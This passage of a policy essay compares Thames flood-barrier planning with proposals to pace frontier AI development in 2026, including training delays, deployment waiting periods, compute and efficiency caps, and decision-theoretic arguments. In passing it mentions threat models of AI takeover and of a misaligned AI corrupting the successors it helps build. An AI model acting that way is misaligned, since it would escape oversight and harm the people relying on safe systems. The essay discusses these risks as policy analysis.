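Keeping routes open takes effort because a new barrier needs land on both banks of an estuary where land is in great demand. Until the Agency chooses an option, it needs rights to the land for all of them. In December 2025 it published maps of two areas of interest, one of four square kilometres and one of seven, which it will narrow down. If developers built over both, London would lose its options for a new barrier downstream, no matter how carefully the Agency monitored the sea.

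### What the reviews changed

The Environment Agency checks ten indicators every five years, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, the number of barrier closures and the number of people at risk. It reviews the whole plan every ten years. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) reports the first check, which prepared for the full review.

The 2021 monitoring report found that the sea at Southend, at the mouth of the estuary, had risen by about 15 cm since 1911, with about two thirds of that rise since 1990. The share of walls and embankments in the required condition had fallen from 98.6% to 97.5% in five years. The full update followed in April 2023. The table compares it with the original plan, using the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

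| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choice of barrier option | 2050 | 2040 |
| Barrier option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Planning time for downstream walls | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Estimated cost to 2100 | about £11 billion | £16.2 billion |

The upstream date was sensitive to sea level, because the Agency had adopted a higher projection and a higher starting level for spring tides. Brand and Haigh also supplied a tool that simulates future closures, including tidal cycles, storm surges and forecasting errors, and its results helped set the critical deadlines. But the Agency brought the choice of barrier forward by ten years, although the date of need stayed at 2070, because it had concluded that planning and approval would take longer. An error in the estimated lead time can evidently matter as much as an error in the climate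 forecast, and it is much easier to correct.

The cost estimate rose by around 50%, partly through inflation and partly because the defences were deteriorating faster than expected, according to the Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100*.

### Warnings that come late

Some indicators change little until the problem is close. By 2020 the number of barrier closures showed no statistically significant increase, although the sea was rising more than twice as fast as its average rate over the century. e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, a repost of a Guardian article, gives 35 closures in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 74 in the 2010s. But 50 of the closures in the 2010s came in a single year, 2013–14, most of them to relieve river flooding. Without that year, the 2010s would have had fewer closures than the 1990s.

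Closures are likely to stay low and then climb steeply, because each small rise in sea level lifts many more ordinary high tides to the level that requires closing the gates. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that closures should reach 50 a year by 2035, roughly ten times the average since 2021. An agency that waited for a clear trend in closures would start too late, just as a monitor who waits for proof of an AI acceleration may have little time left to respond. Sea level gives earlier warning than closures do, and measurements of the Antarctic ice might give earlier warning still.

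A trigger does not help if the sea rises faster than new defences can be built. Lonsdale and colleagues asked people involved in managing the Thames to respond to an imaginary collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, beginning in 2030 and raising the sea by five metres in a century. At that rate, the present barrier would reach its limit around 2039, a year before the Agency is due to choose its successor. The participants split between rebuilding London around the water and building a new barrier downstream, and the researchers warned that such disagreement could paralyse policy. The researchers considered the scenario highly unlikely, but monitoring alone would not prepare London for it. A government worried about it would have to shorten the lead time in advance, by buying land and completing designs it might never use.

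The Agency may already be short of time for a more ordinary reason, which is wear on the barrier. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, relays the Financial Times report, in which senior Agency officials blame heavier use for the wear and say that London may need a replacement between 2050 and 2060. Construction could take up to thirty years, which would put the decision between 2020 and 2030, not 2040. These are unnamed officials' estimates, and the Agency said publicly only that it is "actively assessing options". But they agree with Ivan Haigh, who was fairly confident in the Guardian article that the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060, provided that the Agency stopped closing it for river floods, improved its tidal forecasts and at some point raised London's walls.

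Each of those measures depends on people who may resist or delay. The Environment Agency plans to stop using the barrier against river floods by 2035, which leaves parts of west London at greater risk. Its *West London Communities project* was still consulting residents in 2026 about what to do instead. Landowners other than the Agency maintain 88% of the estuary's fixed defences. An 1879 act lets the Agency repair neglected walls in London and charge the owners, but Rosanes reports doubts inside the Agency that it can get so many landowners to raise their walls in time. No one has yet assigned the £20 billion to a budget.

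Governments have failed at this stage before. Hurricane Betsy's flooding of New Orleans in 1965 was a clear warning, and Congress authorised new defences that it expected to take about 13 years. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, forty years after Betsy, the US Army Corps of Engineers was still building them and expected to finish in 2015. Faulty design also contributed to the disaster, so finishing on time might not have prevented it.

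A trigger in a published plan at least makes delay visible. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) shows that a summary of the 15-year monitoring review appeared on 6 August 2026, and the Agency has committed to reassessing every barrier option by 2030. If its officials are right about the wear, 2030 is the last year it could start a thirty-year project and finish by 2060.

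## Pacing AI development in 2026 when the threshold is uncertain

Anthropic has started to slow parts of its own work without knowing whether AI research is above or below the threshold. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Critics who want the company to do far more have calculated that these steps gain days or weeks.

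People in this debate call such measures pacing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. Pacing sets the speed of development rather than stopping it, as a pause would. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports the distinction but complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice.

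The idea of pacing AI development gained support in July 2026, when 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up AI progress, and warned that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

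### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that safety work needed time to keep up. He still opposes a pause, for three reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

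*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of the delay. Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and better protection against weight theft than it could then provide. It therefore moved pretraining from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the other steps. The 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and safety and security researchers can use a new model immediately. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments. The wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed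 limit’ on AI* (2026).

He wants the law to go further, with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days that a qualified agency could extend. Under his proposal, the government could also block the training or use of models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Competition explains much of the gap between 14 days and 60. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the reasoning by supposing that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic leads and 60% if a rival does. Anthropic would then worsen the odds by stopping alone, but a law that slowed every company would not. The weakness of this argument is that every company can assign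 itself the higher probability.

Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement, but evaluators working inside the company might be able to, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun to work with some.

### How much time the measures buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for the delay and for both lengths of wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate how a wait would change the date of superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose capping the share of computing power that a company devotes to capabilities research.

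| Measure | What it postpones, and by how much | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | dangerous capabilities, 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | full automation of AI research, 2 weeks; of nearly all white-collar work, 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | superintelligence, 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every model | full automation of AI research, 2 months; of nearly all white-collar work, 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
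| 60-day wait for every model | superintelligence, 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | the intelligence explosion, about a year | Larsen and Dean |

All of these figures come from one project or its model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low.

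Delaying a training run by six weeks postpones superintelligence by only a few days because the company keeps doing research in the meantime. A waiting period postpones it by longer because it recurs with every model. In Gould and Bostock's simulations, each day of the waiting period postpones superintelligence by more than two days. Researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable, and this limits the delay.

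The 2–3 days is a fair measure of the delay as a slowdown, and Amodei presented the delay partly as pacing, calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But he gave security and alignment as the main reasons. If Anthropic secures its systems before it trains a more dangerous model, thieves can't steal that model from the weaker systems, even if the delay barely changes when anything else happens.

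Amodei describes the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The comparison is slightly inaccurate. Control rods lower the reactor's equivalent of r by absorbing neutrons, so that each fission causes, on average, only one more. A waiting period lengthens the generation time without changing r.

This makes the rule useful when r is unknown. If a generation of models takes six months, a 14-day wait lengthens it by at most 8%. If a generation takes one month, the same wait can lengthen it by almost half, and if it takes two weeks, the wait can double it. The rule therefore has little effect if progress is slowing and a larger effect if it is accelerating, without anyone having to work out which is happening.

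By Ord's conditions, a wait that applied to every improvement would also rule out a finite-time singularity. But growth could still be very fast. In the fixed-delay model of Li and colleagues, with r = 1.39 and a 14-day delay, the logarithm of A doubles about once a month.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day figure. He compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85. He assumes six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to 12 weeks at most.

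The wording of the rule also matters, because a company could keep improving the tools around a model or claim that a new version does not advance the frontier. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a rule that an auditor could check. The developer would file a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and for a fixed number of days could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90. The auditor could release one named version early to deal with an emergency.

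A cap on computing power works sooner than a deployment lag. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, so a 15% cap would immediately cut that by more than three quarters. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate the two policies about equally and would ideally combine them, using the cap for an immediate slowdown and the lag for its longer-term effects.

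### Triggers in company frameworks and in law

Safety frameworks set out which capabilities require which safeguards, and several developers included triggers for automated AI research in theirs. Companies revise these frameworks often. The table lists the main triggers from 2025.

| Framework | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | a superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
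| Anthropic, May 2025 | one year's growth in training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, equals two average years' growth from 2018 to 2024 | stronger security for the model's weights |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates | stronger security, and a safety review before large internal deployments |

These triggers depend on the pace of progress or on what a model can do. None requires an estimate of r, so a company could respond to fast but slowing progress as well as to accelerating progress.

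However, each trigger creates its own threshold. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to show whether the company has crossed a trigger set at twice the old rate, even if the estimate and the trigger use the same baseline. It does show that progress is still well short of a fivefold trigger. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has reached its own trigger.

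California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mainly require developers to assess and disclose risks, and neither limits how fast AI may improve its successor. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of AI. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include loss of control under the accompanying code of practice.

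Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum standard and lets states go further in most areas. He also thinks that complying with such a law should not protect companies from being sued for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both positions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### A cap on efficiency

Tadepalli proposes acting on the threshold directly by capping efficiency gains at one doubling for each doubling of cumulative research. In his model, this cap would keep efficiency returns from exceeding 1 and so rule out an explosion, however fast capability improved.

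He targets efficiency because it is closer to its threshold than capability is. At his baseline, efficiency returns would have to fall by about 6% to reach their threshold, while capability returns would have to fall by 71%.

The 6% figure depends heavily on the baseline r, because a regulator has to remove a fraction 1 − 1/r of returns to bring them down to 1. The table applies this formula across Tadepalli's 95% interval. Under its assumption that research staff grow about 2.4-fold a year, the cap would limit efficiency growth to the same rate.

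| Efficiency returns | Growth in efficiency without a cap | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.5-fold a year | none |
| 1.07 | 2.5-fold | about 6% |
| 1.5 | 3.6-fold | 33% |
| 2.52 | 8.7-fold | 60% |

Hardly anyone would notice the cap at the baseline, but at the top of the interval it would eliminate most of the yearly efficiency gains, including the falling prices customers enjoy. Companies would then fight it much harder.

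If a regulator ordered a flat 6% cut without knowing r, the chance that efficiency returns exceed 1 would fall only from 56% to about 50%, treating Tadepalli's draws as probabilities. Lowering it to 25% would take a cut of about 30%, and lowering it to 10% would take about 46%. A cap avoids this problem in principle because it restricts development only as much as needed. In practice, the regulator would have to measure the growth of efficiency, which is the input that researchers disagree about most.

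Companies could also game the cap. It limits the ratio of efficiency growth to research growth, so a company could comply by expanding its research faster, which is the opposite of pacing. A limit on efficiency growth itself would close that loophole.

A regulator also cannot easily separate efficiency research from other AI research. In Tadepalli's model, a system that writes better code at the same cost counts as more efficient, though most people would call it more capable. The cap might also fail to prevent an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which his model leaves out.

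### When a precaution is worth its cost

Deciding whether to take a precaution can be simpler than forecasting whether AI progress will accelerate. Suppose the precaution means giving up 1 unit of value but prevents a loss of D units if progress accelerates. If the probability of acceleration is p, the precaution prevents an average loss of pD, so it is worth taking when p is above 1/D.

When D is 10, it is worthwhile if the chance exceeds 10%, so someone who puts the chance at 20% and someone who puts it at 80% should make the same choice. When D is 2, the threshold is 50%, and those two people should choose differently.

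The value of perfect information is the most a government should pay to learn for certain, before choosing, whether progress will accelerate.

| Chance of acceleration | Best choice, D = 10 | Value of perfect information, D = 10 | Best choice, D = 2 | Value of perfect information, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | act | 0.8 | do nothing | 0.2 |
| 50% | act | 0.5 | either | 0.5 |
| 80% | act | 0.2 | act | 0.2 |

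In the first row with D at 10, a government without the information acts, at a cost of 1. With the information, it acts only in the 20% of cases where progress will accelerate, which reduces the average cost to 0.2 and saves 0.8. The information is worth this much even though the choice without it is clear, because it lets the government avoid acting in the 80% of cases where acting would be unnecessary.

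Research rarely offers certainty, so suppose a study can establish only whether the chance is 20% or 80%, and both seem equally likely beforehand. With D at 10, the study is worth nothing because the government would act whatever it found. With D at 2, it is worth 0.3. Further debate about the odds is therefore useful mainly when the precaution is expensive compared with the loss it averts.

Measuring how fast efficiency grows, by contrast, could rule acceleration out. In Tadepalli's simulations, no explosion occurs in the fifth of draws where efficiency grows most slowly. If his model were right, knowing the growth rate would save a government the cost of the precaution at least a fifth of the time, so with D at 10 the measurement would be worth at least 0.2.

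### Partial protection, lost benefits and late warnings

Real precautions are more complicated than this. The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows how likely acceleration must be for the precaution to be worth taking.

| Assumption | D = 10 | D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 50% |
| The precaution averts only half the loss | 20% | never |
| It also forfeits benefits worth 1 if progress accelerates | 11% | never |
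| It also averts a harm of 0.5 that happens if progress does not accelerate | 5% | 33% |
| The government recovers half the cost if progress does not accelerate | 5% | 33% |

Partial protection matters most for the measures now under discussion. A precaution that averts only a fifth of a loss of 10 prevents a loss of 2, as in the D = 2 case, so the decision again depends on the odds. Anyone who cites the enormous stakes of AI to justify a policy also has to show how much of the danger that policy removes.

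Harm that would occur without acceleration has the opposite effect. If the precaution averts harm worth more than 1 even when progress slows, it is worth taking at any probability of acceleration, so the decision doesn't depend on the threshold. Better protection of model weights is probably an example, because criminals and foreign governments have reasons to steal a powerful model whatever the value of r.

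A government could also wait for a warning. Suppose it can avert the whole loss at a cost of 1 if the warning comes in time, but cannot reverse the loss otherwise. With even odds of acceleration and D at 10, waiting beats acting now only if the chance of a timely warning is above 89%. If the chance of acceleration is 20% and D is still 10, the chance of a timely warning needs to be above only 56%. With even odds and D at 2, waiting is better if there is any chance of a timely warning.

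The statistical test of Li and colleagues suggests that 89% is far too high to expect if the evidence consists of a few major model releases. Like a new Thames barrier, a precaution with a long lead time would come too late if work on it began only once an acceleration was clear.

The effects of a delay can be irreversible too. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably become an "AI winter". If that is right, a government could not halve the harm from a pause by ending it early. The argument is much weaker against a 14-day wait, which would hardly threaten investment.

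### Whether policy should turn on the threshold

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued for preparing now. They wrote that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and that some of the resulting problems, such as extreme concentration of power, would leave too little time to respond. Their case does not depend only on r, because they also considered rapid progress without a software intelligence explosion.

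Others now want to go beyond preparation and stop development. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks that superintelligence may come in early 2028 and that avoiding catastrophe could require aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause, because he thinks AI could take over within a similar period. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown.

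The best published evidence for waiting is the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself. A government that trusted this estimate might reasonably hold off on a costly pause. But the estimate would be a poor reason to reject cheap measures, because progress can be very fast even below the threshold.

Several of the dangers Ord lists do not depend on which side of the threshold AI research is on. Faster research could outpace work on safety, larger jumps between models would leave society less chance to learn from the harm caused by moderately powerful ones, and a misaligned AI that helps build its successors could corrupt them all. A tenfold increase in the pace of research could cause each of these problems even if the pace then declined. On this view, r affects how long the danger grows, but decisions this year should be based on the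 speed of progress and the state of the safeguards.

Proposals for pacing AI development differ on when to slow down. Amodei would block a model that crosses a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to a closely related scheme in which auditors decide whether a company has shown that its model is safe. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, which is unwise even if the driver knows where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. He also doubts that anyone yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. His objection supports slowing down early but doesn't establish how much to slow down.

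Slowing AI development could delay cures for disease. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay. The six-week postponement would do far less harm, especially if it delays new capabilities by only two or three days.

The other common objection is that China would catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's main advantage is its roughly ninefold lead in AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow China, whose companies would have less capable models to copy or steal. Both points suggest that the US could delay for months without China catching up. They don't show that it could delay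 for the many years that Lifland believes safety requires, and he accepts that a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement.

### Testing pacing policies across many futures

Researchers have so far applied only parts of the deep-uncertainty methods to these choices. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* lists possible futures. The AI Futures Project goes further by simulating specific policies over wide ranges of inputs and letting visitors to its website explore the results.

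But its headline results are median delays. Scenario discovery could find the conditions under which a 60-day wait produces less than a month of delay, perhaps because a company makes most of its progress through improvements the rule does not cover. The analysis would also have to include other models, such as Tadepalli's and ones in which experiments limit research, because success in only one project's simulation is weak evidence for a policy.

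Delay is also only one of the outcomes that matter. An AI study like the lake studies would have to weigh lost medical benefits and the lead over China against the time gained for safety work. Analysts would disagree about how much each of these is worth at least as much as they disagree about r.

Adaptive planning would be easier to adopt. Amodei's proposal would already let an agency lengthen the waiting period, but it leaves the increase to the agency's discretion. The agency could instead publish a schedule in advance, for example 60 days now and 120 if independent evaluators find that AI has tripled the pace of research. Companies could then plan for the longer wait, and officials would not have to win the argument about acceleration while it was happening.

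Such a schedule needs trusted measurements before it needs a value for r. Jurkovic wants outside groups to start developing them now by assessing AI progress, the automation of research and how companies divide their computing power. Larsen and Dean's audited disclosures would provide the last of these measurements, and a company could begin publishing the disclosures without slowing development.
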